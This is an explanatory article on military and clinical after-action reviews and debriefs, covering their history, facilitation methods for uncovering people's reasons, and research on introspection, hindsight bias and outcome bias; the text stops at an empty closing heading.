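# After-action reviews and team debriefs: how they explain decisions and what they do for performance

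## What is an after-action review, and how is one run?

An after-action review (AAR) is a structured discussion in which the people who carried out a task work out what happened, why it happened and what to do next time. The US Army developed the method in the mid-1970s to give units feedback after mock battles, and people in medicine, aviation, firefighting, policing and business have since adopted it. "Debrief" is the general word for such a discussion, and most research treats the two terms as synonyms. A facilitator guides the discussion, but the participants describe what happened and draw the conclusions. Advocates claim that the method brings out the reasons behind decisions and improves later performance. People who supervise AI agents, systems that pursue a task through a sequence of their own actions, now face the same questions about what an agent did and why.

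### From wartime interviews to the training centers

The historian Samuel Lyman Atwood Marshall originated the practice of questioning a whole group soon after a battle. He belonged to a team that documented the Second World War for the Army as it unfolded. In the Pacific, he could not reconstruct the order of events in a battle from official records, so he gathered the men who had fought as soon as the fighting ended and led them through it together. Morrison and Meliza (1999) put the number of such interviews in the European theater alone at more than 2,000 in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, a history published by the Army's behavioral research institute.

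Marshall wanted a record, whereas the Army's trainers needed a way to tell units how they had done. Until the 1970s they relied on the performance critique. Umpires decided who had won a mock battle from factors such as the numbers, speed and noise of the attackers. Well after the battle, the senior umpire lectured the unit on its errors. Soldiers resented the lecture and doubted the verdict because it rested on opinion. By the early 1970s, trainers broadly agreed that the critique was counterproductive.

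Its replacement depended on better equipment. In 1971 the Army's chief of staff, General William Westmoreland, asked a board of officers for new ways to train whole units. The board favored a laser system that would take at least twelve years to develop and field, and it asked the Army Research Institute for a stopgap. The institute's first system reached units in 1973. Each soldier had a six-power telescope on his rifle and a number on his helmet. A soldier who could read an opponent's number fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, and a controller on the other side declared that opponent a casualty. Both sides had a record of who had hit whom. In early trials, soldiers gathered unprompted to piece together what had happened. The institute's researchers designed a procedure for such conversations, the AAR, modeled on Marshall's interviews.

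Bosley, Onoszko and colleagues (1979), in *Improved Tactical Engagement Simulation Training Techniques*, wrote the institute's first guide for people leading these reviews. They saw one advantage over Marshall's method of talking to survivors, which was that after an exercise the "casualties" and the enemy can speak too. They warned that new leaders would tend at first to fall back on the old habit of delivering a critique, and that leaders risked being "eaten alive" if they told two groups fresh from a hard fight what had "really happened".

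The laser equipment arrived in 1980, and in 1982 units began to fight mock battles with it at the Army's National Training Center in California. The center made the AAR its main form of feedback. The first reviews came several years before those battles, though Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, an excerpt from a book on how organizations learn, traces the method to the training centers. By his account, line officers took about a decade to accept it. In the Gulf War, small groups of soldiers held reviews on their own initiative, in foxholes and around vehicles, and in Haiti a few years later the Army built reviews into every phase of the operation.

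The institute's studies found that the telescope-based programs taught tactical skills effectively. But Morrison and Meliza acknowledge that the researchers did not evaluate the AAR separately from the rest of the training, so this early history does not show that the reviews themselves worked.

### One review from start to finish

Morrison and Meliza illustrate the after-action review with a fictional tank company. One platoon was supposed to cover another with fire but didn't, and the enemy destroyed the other platoon as it crossed open ground.

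The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) tells leaders to plan a formal review six to eight weeks before the exercise. They choose a facilitator, often an observer who follows the unit and keeps timed notes, and look for a site with a view of the ground where the action takes place. The review lasts 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, about an hour for a company, and about two hours for a battalion or larger unit. An informal review needs almost none of this preparation. In the Army's example, a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post reviews the fight using pinecones to represent its members.

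The facilitator opens with the ground rules. Anyone with a useful observation should speak, whatever their rank, and anyone may disagree respectfully, because nobody has all the information. Garvin adds that facilitators forbid personal attacks and attempts to find someone to blame, and that the Army keeps mistakes soldiers admit in a review out of their personnel evaluations. Skilled facilitators try to get the commander to admit an error early, which makes it easier for others to do the same. The protection does not cover concealment, and one officer whom Garvin quotes describes hiding a fact as "death to your career".

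Next the group restates what was supposed to happen: the mission, the commander's intent and the standard for each task. Standards can be very exact, as in Garvin's example of hitting a tank that is moving at 20 miles per hour over uneven ground, at night, from 2,000 yards, with an 80 percent success rate. In the tank company, the group identifies at this stage a task that the plan had only implied. The covering platoon had to hold a position from which it could see the enemy and fire if the other platoon came under attack.

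Then the participants reconstruct what actually happened, usually in chronological order, which helps them remember. The facilitator collects accounts from as many positions as possible, and in a formal review the enemy commander explains his plan. The tank company learns at this point that the covering platoon reached its position late. At the training centers, these accounts can be checked against extensive records. An exercise for three or four thousand people has about 600 observers, and instruments log the movement of vehicles and the time and place of each shot. Units in the field often lack these records, and Garvin compares their way of settling the facts to majority rule, which can end an argument with the wrong answer. He recommends holding the review the same day if possible, before memories fade, and bringing in unbiased observers.

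The group asks why things happened only after it has agreed on the facts. Sometimes the answer is obvious. A sergeant in Haiti returned several hours late from a convoy to the beach because a truck had stuck in the sand and he had not packed a tow bar. The late platoon is harder to explain. A timeline might show that a series of long halts delayed it, but to understand why it halted, the group needs to know what the platoon leader believed at the time. Psychologists call such beliefs a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a task, situation or teammate works. A leader who halts because he thinks the other platoon is still far behind is acting on a mental model, possibly a mistaken one.

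The Army has not always made "why it happened" a separate step in the review. An older U.S. Army field manual, FM 25-101 (1990), lists it among the things a review should cover, and the four questions in Garvin's account also include it. In the 2013 guide and the U.S. Army's *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), the corresponding step is to determine what was right or wrong with what happened. The 2013 guide still mentions soldiers discovering the reasons for themselves, but a group can complete the step as the Army now words it by comparing the result with the standard, without discussing anyone's reasons.

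Under the Army guidelines that Garvin reports, the group should spend half of the review on what to do next time, a quarter on what was planned and what happened together, and a quarter on the causes. The group makes one list of things to sustain and another of things to improve. The tank company, for example, might settle on a better way to coordinate covering fire with movement. Successes are hard to explain because little stands out as the cause when a unit meets its standards.

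Some problems take several reviews. Garvin describes soldiers in Haiti who had little success clearing guns from suspected rebel strongholds. In one review they recalled that local people feared the military police's German shepherds, and they put the dogs in front in the next town. In another they noted that they had met no women, and a woman then commanded the unit that entered the next village. After a third they stopped confronting people in the streets and went from house to house. Garvin reports better results after each change. The episode illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence of its effect because the soldiers were also moving between places and gaining practice.

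Finally, somebody has to make the changes, and the U.S. Army has the unit name those people before the review ends. Under the 2013 guide, the facilitator then leaves so that leaders and soldiers can talk in private, and the unit retrains on whatever it did badly or rewrites its standing procedures. The Army's current handbook on these reviews, a training circular that the Army announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), has a chapter on follow-up. Commanders take the results into training meetings, where, according to the Army's *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026), they decide whether to adjust the training plan.

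### Beyond the Army

Outside the military, researchers have studied AARs most in health care. *After-Action Reviews*, a 2021 research summary by QIC-WD for child welfare agencies, also lists aviation, the fire service, emergency management and business as users, though there are fewer studies in those fields. The terms "after-event review" and "guided team self-correction" refer to much the same thing. The Army designed the method for teams, but trainers now use it with individuals as well.

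A hospital debrief can take three minutes or less, according to *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In TeamSTEPPS, the agency's teamwork program for health care, the team recounts the key events, analyzes why they occurred, and agrees on what to repeat and what to change. The team leader typically runs the debrief. Most of the Army experts in Garvin's account would advise against that except in a small, close group, because the person in charge is too often intimidating. A surgical team may be small enough to avoid this problem, but it also has a steep hierarchy.

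Police chiefs borrowed more directly from the Army. *After Action Review*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), has almost the same four questions and ground rules that Garvin reports, including the rule that reviews stay out of personnel evaluations. Companies have had trouble with the last step. CBS News's *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project that had already stumbled twice and realized that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again.

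### What counts as a debrief

Debriefs range from a three-minute hospital huddle to a two-hour battalion review, so it is hard to say whether they work in general. Researchers usually address such a question with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, such as thirty small trials of debriefing, into one average. Because some studies measure game scores and others hospital records, researchers first convert each result to a common scale. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average). If people who held a debrief average 75 points on a test, those without one average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 5/10, or 0.5.

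An average of this kind means little unless the studies concern the same activity, so researchers have counted an activity as a debrief only if it has four elements.

| Element | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Active self-learning | Participants help to work out the lessons | Passive receipt of feedback; a coach who simply tells people how to improve |
| Developmental intent | The main purpose is improvement, without punishment | Performance appraisals; learning that happens incidentally |
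| Specific events | The discussion concerns a particular event or episode | General talk about strengths and weaknesses; all-round ratings of competence |
| Multiple information sources | Several team members contribute, or one person plus an outside source such as an observer or a video | A private diary; solitary reflection |

Performance appraisals are excluded because raters tend to rate less accurately when they know their ratings will affect administrative decisions, and people share less information when they fear punishment. The Army's AARs come close to being appraisals, since commanders use them to assess the unit as a whole, but commanders keep individual admissions off the record.

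In a debrief, the people involved in an event analyze it themselves, mainly for their own use, and they can do this even when nothing went wrong. In an accident investigation, they are witnesses, and investigators gather testimony and physical evidence, reach their own findings and usually report them to an authority.

Psychological debriefing after trauma is easy to confuse with an AAR because it has the same name and a similar opening. The best-known form is critical incident stress debriefing, which Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed for emergency crews. *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* (Ancarani, Garijo Añaños and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in which the group begins with the facts of the incident, then discusses thoughts and emotions, physical and emotional symptoms, and ways of coping. The session is meant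 to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), so trials measure symptoms rather than task performance, which Army-style debriefs improve.

Cochrane's review of 15 trials, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, found that a single session of psychological debriefing neither prevented PTSD nor reduced distress. One trial found a higher risk of PTSD a year later. NICE also advises against the practice for individuals and groups in *Rationale and impact*, which explains the reasoning behind England's clinical guideline. Some researchers object that many of the trials Cochrane reviewed departed from the original method, as Stileman and Jones (2023) report in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*. But Ancarani and colleagues found only mixed results in six studies of rescue and emergency personnel, the people for whom Mitchell designed the method.

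## How does a debrief bring out why people acted as they did?

Maps and videos don't show beliefs like the platoon leader's, so the facilitator has to work back to them from something people could see.

In *There's No Such Thing as "Nonjudgmental" Debriefing*, a paper for instructors who train clinicians on simulated patients, Rudolph, Simon and colleagues (2006) describe how people act on "frames", which are similar to mental models and include knowledge, assumptions and feelings. Frames lead to actions, and actions lead to results. Anyone in the room can observe the actions and most of the results, but has to infer the frames. In a follow-up, *Debriefing with Good Judgment*, Rudolph, Simon and colleagues (2007) argue that people learn by working back from the result to the action to the frame.

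Their main example comes from one of their own debriefings. A trainee anesthesiologist, whom they call Damon, had an unresponsive patient whose oxygen level was falling. He left the bedside to look for a bag mask, a device for pumping air into the lungs by hand, and kept looking while the patient got worse. Damon knew how serious the situation was, but he believed he could not help anyone breathe without a bag mask, so he put finding one before everything else.

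### Working back from the action

The group starts with a timeline. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) advises accident investigators to write it in the everyday language of the work, without psychological terms. He considers even "diagnosis" and "decision making" too broad at this stage, because each covers a lot of behavior and is easy to mistake for an insight. The right level of detail depends on the task. Roth and Gogalniceanu (2026) report in *The Fighter Pilot Debrief* that fighter pilots may spend half an hour reviewing a one-minute fight, four to six seconds at a time.

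The facilitator then stops the story at a decision point, a moment when the person could have acted differently. Klein and MacGregor's *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (1988) includes moments when the person saw no alternative but a less experienced colleague might have done something else. Such a moment may not have felt like a choice. Dekker points out that people in the middle of an event often carry on with what they are doing because nothing has given them a reason to reconsider.

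Even people who consider alternatives may not compare them. The fire commanders in Klein and MacGregor's account often recognized a situation as a familiar kind and took the usual action for it. In harder cases they imagined one option at a time. A commander who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of a harness and saw that it would not work, rejected a second piece of equipment, and settled on a ladder belt. He did not compare the three. If a facilitator asks him why he preferred the belt to the harness, he may describe a comparison that never took place.

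It is safer to ask what the person saw, expected and wanted. Roe (2024), in *Local rationality questions*, gives British maternity safety investigators prompts such as "Describe what you were focusing on" and "Describe what you were expecting to happen". Another prompt is to ask what the person would have told a colleague about the situation at that point, which ties the answer to what they knew then. Roe tells investigators not to use the word "mistake" with staff. Kolbe, Schmutz and colleagues (2021), in *Team debriefings in healthcare*, advise that if the questions distress someone, the leader should stop pressing for details and listen.

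Next, the group compares the answers with the record. *Improving pilots' tactical decisions in air combat training* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2024) examines Finnish Air Force debriefs in which instructors and students watched a computer reconstruction of the mission. The instructor picked a decision point and asked the student to compare the replay with what they had thought was happening. Asking students only whether they had understood the situation would not be enough, because a student who had confidently misunderstood it would say yes.

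Comparing what a student believed during a fight with what was happening can reverse an instructor's judgment of a decision. A student who misunderstands a fight wins it only by luck, and one who understands it can still lose by bad luck. An instructor who looks only at outcomes praises the first student, who then keeps his mistaken view, and corrects the second, who begins to doubt what he had right.

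### Why the action made sense at the time

These questions rest on a principle that safety researchers call local rationality. People do what seems reasonable to them, given their knowledge, goals, time and attention. *Systems Thinking for Safety*, guidance from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organization, includes this among its basic principles. Dekker argues that if an action had not made sense to the person, they would have done something else. An investigator should therefore ask why it made sense before asking where the person went wrong.

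One of Dekker's cases is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. Shortly before the crash, the aircraft turned left, toward the mountains. The manufacturer later listed the instruments that would have shown the crew the turn. Dekker argues that the list proves only that the information was in the cockpit, not that two pilots with several other things to do would have noticed it. He objects equally to the official finding that the crew were in a hurry, because investigators put it together from remarks spread over more than half an hour of flight, each with its own context.

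Statements about what people could have done have the same weakness. Knowing that the Cali crew could have turned down a late change of runway may help someone design a safeguard, but it does not explain why they accepted the change.

A remedy that addresses only the action can therefore miss the cause. An instructor who knows only that Damon searched for too long might tell him to watch the monitor more closely, even though he went looking because he heard its tone falling. An instructor who knows what Damon believed can teach him other ways to get oxygen into a patient, such as breathing into a mask by mouth.

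Local rationality works better as a starting assumption than as a finding, because a reviewer with enough goodwill can construct a sensible belief behind almost any action. Dekker accepts that any reconstruction is an approximation, and he asks investigators to link each conclusion to specific evidence so that others can dispute it. The principle also does not explain slips well. A pilot who reads the situation correctly and picks the right maneuver but flies it clumsily had no mistaken belief to uncover. Rudolph and colleagues make an exception for the rare trainee who is willfully negligent or malevolent, and recommend counseling or discipline instead.

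### Three ways of asking

Rudolph and colleagues developed "debriefing with good judgment" because they were dissatisfied with their own teaching. For years the instructors at their simulation center had kept their criticism to themselves and asked leading questions, hoping trainees would work it out themselves. Some trainees became confused, and others suspected a hidden motive. The instructors also told trainees that mistakes were open to discussion, but avoided discussing them.

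Under the new method, the instructor makes an observation, states a concern and then asks a question without knowing the answer. Damon's instructor might say that he saw Damon leave the patient to find the bag mask and thought there might be other ways to supply oxygen, and then ask, "how were you seeing the situation at that time?" If the instructor asked only what the patient's oxygen level had been at that moment, Damon would have to guess the concern behind the question.

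In the debriefing, it took two questions to bring out Damon's reasoning. He first said he had needed the equipment because he knew the patient would not improve without help. The instructor called that reasonable, added that the search seemed to have kept Damon from trying anything else, and asked what he had been considering. Damon then said that breathing comes before circulation, so he had needed the device before he could do anything else, an answer that gave the instructor something specific to teach.

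The case for the method rests on theory and the experience of its four inventors, who had led about 2,000 debriefings with it, rather than on a trial comparing it with other methods. The inventors acknowledge that it is harder to use with trainees who have learned never to contradict a senior person.

In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (1989), Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor adapted an interview technique that the psychologist John Flanagan had published in 1954. They wanted to draw out what experienced people know when they make decisions under time pressure. Klein and MacGregor's 1988 report, published by the Army institute behind the AAR, describes the procedure in detail. The interviewer chooses a difficult incident and lets the person tell it from beginning to end with few interruptions, to come across as a listener and not an interrogator. Together they build a timeline,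 then go back through the incident one decision point at a time.

On this second pass the interviewer has a stock of questions:

- What did you notice? (For a firefighter, it might be the color of the smoke.)
- When did your goal change, for example from putting out the fire to evacuating the building?
- Did it remind you of an earlier incident?
- What information did you want but not have?
- What might have happened if you had not acted?

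Asking about earlier incidents can turn up reasons that an observer would not guess. One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street after fire burned away its supports.

A full interview of this kind takes a long time, so Mansikka and colleagues taught 26 Finnish flying instructors a shortened version. Observers sat in on 41 debriefs before the course and 56 after it. The instructors picked out about six decision points per debrief in both periods, but the number of times they asked about the knowledge behind each decision rose from 0.95 to 2.05. The observers recorded no questions before the course about what the student had expected to happen next, and only about one for every four debriefs afterwards. The study shows that a short course can change what instructors ask. It is weaker evidence that the course improved students'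 flying, because the later students, who scored slightly higher, were a different class, and instructors who had taken the course scored them.

Roth and Gogalniceanu define three categories that US Air Force fighter pilots use to sort errors by where they arose. In an input error, the pilot misperceived the situation. In a decision error, the pilot understood the situation but chose the wrong action. In an output error, the pilot understood the situation and chose the right action but did not carry it out as intended. Many pilots call these perception, decision and execution errors.

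In *Fighter Feedback*, Martin and Perry explain how a flight leader identifies the type of error another pilot made. The leader states the error plainly and checks that the pilot agrees it was one. The leader then asks open questions about how the pilot perceived events, and names the type of error only after hearing the answers. The last step is a fix for that cause. AOPA's *How debriefs build better pilots*, an article by a former Air Force instructor for civilian flying schools, gives a question for each type of error. The instructor can ask whether the student missed or misinterpreted an instruction, whether the student applied the wrong rule, or whether the student lacked a skill or missed a checklist item.

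Martin and Perry, two Air Force majors, want military prosecutors to debrief in the same way, and their courtroom example shows why it matters how an error is labeled. A junior prosecutor is cross-examining a witness when the defense objects, and she drops the line of questioning without arguing. Someone watching could not tell which of two reasons she had. She may have thought the questioning was going badly and taken the objection as a chance to move on. That is an error of perception, and her senior colleague should go back through the testimony with her to find out what gave her that impression. Or she may have had no answer to the objection, in which case she needs to prepare replies.

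The categories are not clear-cut. Martin and Perry count a lawyer's inability to make out what the objection was as a failure of execution, but under Roth and Gogalniceanu's definitions she misperceived the situation. A label such as "perception error" helps the group decide where to look, but someone still has to find out why the person saw things that way.

The methods differ most on when the questioner should reveal an opinion. Rudolph and colleagues want the instructor to state a concern before asking the question. Klein and MacGregor listen to the whole story before asking theirs. Fighter pilots state the error at once but don't say what caused it. Revealing an opinion early may steer the participant's answer, but concealing it may leave the participant trying to guess it. Rudolph and colleagues had tried concealing their opinions and thought the guessing did more harm.

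### What the rest of the team adds

A skilled interviewer could use any of these methods with one person, but in a group, members can also supply facts that the others lacked. Pilots on the same mission fly in different places, listen to different radio frequencies and see different things on their sensors, so Roth and Gogalniceanu have them combine their accounts with the raw data. Firefighters may be out of one another's sight for most of a fire, and Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018) argue in *Debriefs* that firefighters need to talk afterwards to reach any agreement about why the response went as it did.

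This pooling does not happen automatically. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of nearly 4,800 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. Groups that share what only one or a few members know tend to decide better, but groups spend most of their time on what every member already knows, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Talk Is Not About Info*. The paper also reports that structured discussion increases sharing. A facilitator provides this kind of structure by asking each person in turn what they saw. The studies covered teamwork in general, so they support the reasoning behind group debriefs but do not test debriefs themselves.

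Team members also learn what the others were thinking. Rudolph and colleagues describe a simulated resuscitation that became chaotic because nobody was clearly in charge. Diana had more or less taken the lead but had not said so, because she was unsure of herself and did not want to seem bossy. Eliza wanted Diana in charge but kept quiet to avoid putting her on the spot. When the debriefer asked what they would have thought if Diana had claimed the role, Ricardo said he would have been relieved. Diana had feared a reaction that her colleagues did not have, and she could not have learned this from a video.

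*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes the review as a way for a team to build a shared mental model, which is the part of their understanding of a task that members agree on. Members can also agree on something that is wrong. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief may reinforce an inaccurate story and spread responsibility so widely that nobody deals with the problem.

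### An invented example: the late injection

In this invented case, a woman comes into an emergency department with a severe allergic reaction, and a lead physician, a resident and a nurse treat her. The hospital's drug cabinet releases epinephrine only after someone enters an electronic order. At 2:04 the lead physician says, "She needs epinephrine." The order goes in at 2:10, and the nurse gives the injection a minute later.

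A supervisor watches the video and sees the nurse standing at the drug cabinet for six minutes while the patient gets worse. She concludes that the nurse hesitated, and signs her up for a course on allergic emergencies.

In the debrief that follows, the facilitator puts the request, the order and the injection on a timeline and goes back to 2:04. "I noticed that you waited at the cabinet," he says to the nurse, "and it worried me, because the patient was getting worse. What did you think was happening?" The nurse says she had seen the resident typing and thought he was entering the order, so she expected the drawer to unlock at any second.

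The resident says he was ordering blood tests. A minute earlier, the lead physician had ordered fluids on his own tablet, and the resident assumed the physician had ordered the epinephrine the same way. The lead physician had seen the nurse go straight to the cabinet when he spoke and thought she had entered the order there. The computer log shows the fluids at 2:03, the blood tests at 2:05 and no epinephrine until 2:10, when the nurse asked aloud who had ordered it.

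All three wanted the patient to have the drug immediately, and each had a reason to think that the order had been placed. A fighter pilot would record their mistaken beliefs as three errors of perception. The nurse's account is enough to explain why she waited, but the group needs all three accounts to understand why nobody corrected her.

| | Before the debrief | After the debrief |
|---|---|---|
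| What happened | The nurse waited at the cabinet for six minutes | Nobody entered the order for six minutes, because each member thought a colleague had done it |
| Why | She hesitated | The lead physician's request named nobody, and nobody confirmed it |
| Remedy | Train the nurse to act faster in allergic emergencies | The lead physician names one person, who repeats the request and says when the order is in |

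The course would teach the nurse that epinephrine is urgent, which she already knew, and she could still have to wait for a drawer to open next time. If the lead physician names someone and hears no reply, he can ask again within seconds. The team can test the new routine in a simulation by timing the gap between the request and the order.

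## Do people explain events better after a debrief, and are their explanations accurate?

A computer log supported the team's explanation of the late injection, but most decisions leave no such record of what people believed. Researchers have shown that people give fuller explanations after a debrief, but those explanations can still be wrong.

### Fuller explanations

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, followed 98 soldiers in an elite Israeli army unit through a navigation course. Each soldier memorized a route and then walked it alone, trying to reach about five points as fast as he could. Afterwards he reviewed the exercise with a commander for about 15 minutes. These reviews had always focused on what went wrong. For one week, the commanders of one company kept to this approach, while those of a second company also asked about the decisions behind what had gone well. Two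 months later, both companies reviewed successes and failures.

The researchers picked ten soldiers from each company at random and interviewed them three times, each time two hours after a review. Each soldier described one success and one failure from that week and gave every reason he could think of. The researchers drew each account as a map, with a point for every cause or result and an arrow wherever the soldier said one had led to another. For example, if he said he took a wrong turn because he had not had time to study the route, they drew an arrow from study time to performance.

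| Average number of causes and results per map | Before the change | After one week | After both companies reviewed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, company that began with failures only | 3.8 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Successes, company that reviewed both throughout | 4.2 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Failures, company that began with failures only | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Failures, company that reviewed both throughout | 7.1 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

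At the start, soldiers in both companies had much more to say about their failures than their successes. They said more about their successes only once commanders began asking about them. This happened in each company in turn, so a chance difference between the companies is a less likely cause. Soldiers had at first attributed their successes mostly to how they had walked the route or how they had felt, but later they spoke more of planning, study and experience.

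The scores are weaker evidence. Over the last three exercises of the first week of the comparison, the company that reviewed both successes and failures improved from an average of 46 to 76, and the other company from 54 to 71. The difference between those gains is of borderline statistical significance. The company that gained more had started lower, and unusually low scores tend to rise on their own. Ellis and Davidi reply that this company overtook the other instead of just catching up. The army would not allow a group without reviews, so the study cannot show that a review is better than none.

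The maps also cannot show whether the soldiers' explanations were accurate, because the researchers counted the reasons without checking them against an independent account of why a soldier had found or missed a point. A soldier who has spent a week answering questions about his successes will have more to say about them to an interviewer, even if half of his reasons are mistaken. The researchers suspected that richer explanations led to better navigation, but they had too few maps to test this.

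Which questions help most may depend on how the task ended. *Systematic reflection* (Ellis, Carette and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Ellis, Mendel and Nir (2006) in which people reviewed their correct actions, their errors or both. After a failure, every kind of review improved the next performance, and reviewing both improved it most. After a success, people gained most from reviewing only their errors. Ellis and colleagues suggest that people who have just succeeded feel safe enough to discuss mistakes, while people who have just failed may also need to hear what they did right. The soldiers do not clearly belong to either group, because they could find some navigation points and miss others on the same day.

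### What people can report about their own reasons

A debrief relies on people knowing why they acted, and psychologists have long disputed how often they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

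Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and people had to find ways to tie them together. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically took less than 45 seconds to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint afterwards, even when he pressed them. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found helped no one. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

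Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior without consulting any memory of how they decided. They choose a cause that sounds plausible, as an onlooker would, and they are right when that cause is the real one. In another of their studies, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Most students whose copy described the baby's messy crib said the description made the scene more moving. Students whose copy left it out found the scene just as moving, but they predicted that the description would have almost exactly the effect the others had reported.

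If people usually explain themselves this way, a debrief may produce little more than plausible guesses. A platoon leader who says he halted because he thought the other platoon was far behind may be giving the reason a sensible leader would have had. But Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

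Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of the findings but drew a narrower conclusion. In their model, people can report what they were paying attention to if someone asks about it soon afterward. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. The stocking study fits this account because the effect of position appears only in a comparison of many shoppers' choices, so no single shopper could have remembered it.

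Ericsson and Simon also objected to how researchers had worded their questions. In one experiment, the interviewer told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" They doubted that anyone would take this as a request to search their memory. They also pointed out that everyone in Maier's experiment who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who left it out remembered the solution coming to them all at once.

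People can be very accurate when they report what they are attending to. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people stated their rule as they sorted cards. Participants put a card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting cards is much simpler than commanding a platoon, though, and practice makes reporting harder. As a task becomes automatic, people stop attending to its intermediate steps and can no longer describe them. An experienced fire commander may therefore be able to report the color of the smoke but not how he recognized what it meant.

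This supports asking people what they noticed and expected before asking why they acted. It also supports asking early, but a same-day debrief is only a partial remedy, because the contents of short-term memory can disappear within seconds and the debrief still depends on what people stored. In a simulation, an instructor can ask trainees to think aloud as they work. According to Ericsson and Simon, this changes their thinking only if they have to report things they would otherwise have ignored.

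Even an explanation given immediately can be wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent). Counting swaps they reported only later, they detected no more than 26 percent.

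Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. The reasons people gave for choices they had not made were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people were just afraid to say something odd was going on.

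A pilot would probably notice a swapped decision sooner than someone choosing between two strangers' faces, since the choice of face has no consequences. Still, a facilitator should not trust an explanation because it sounds sure or specific. If the facilitator gets a fact wrong and asks a pilot why he turned left when he had turned right, the pilot may fluently explain a turn that never happened. A recording can prevent that mistake, so it is better to settle the facts before discussing the reasons.

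### What knowing the outcome does

People in a debrief usually know how the event ended, which makes it hard to remember how things looked beforehand. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested whether knowing an outcome makes it seem more probable. Participants read a short account of an 1814 war in Nepal between the British and the Gurkhas, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes from the facts in the passage. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21 to 38 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and in every one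 the reported outcome seemed more probable to those who had been told of it, by about 11 percentage points on average.

Readers' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after suffering sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, readers who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

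FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists two failures and one success among later attempts to repeat the work. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. That experiment is closer to a debrief than the first because people had to set aside an outcome they already knew.

Fischhoff took the idea partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Hindsight bias*, he describes her account of how people later blamed the Navy's commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. The same thing could happen to the tank company. Once its members know that the enemy destroyed the exposed platoon, each halt by the covering platoon looks like a step toward disaster, though the halts may have looked like ordinary caution at the time.

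People cannot ignore an outcome when asked to, so a better remedy is to collect judgments from people who do not know it. Before an exercise, each leader can write down what he expects to happen. Afterwards, the facilitator can show an officer from another unit the timeline up to the decision and ask what she would do next. If she would also halt, the group has less reason to call the halt an obvious mistake.

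Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision more favorably if it turned out well, even when people have all the information the decision maker had. In an experiment by Baron and Hershey (1988), students read about a physician who decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. They rated the decision more favorably if the man survived than if he died, although the physician knew of the same risks in both cases. Zakay (1984), cited by Ellis and Davidi, found that managers judged their own decisions in the same way.

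A flying instructor who looks only at who won the fight makes the same mistake, and a team may never review a poor decision that happened to turn out well. Zakay, Ellis and Shevalski (2004) found that the worse the result, the more strongly managers recommended an intensive effort to learn from it. Reviewing successes as well as failures partly corrects this, because a team may discover that it succeeded by accident. But it works only if the team looks for errors in its successes, which Ellis, Mendel and Nir's results support.

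### How discussion can spread an error

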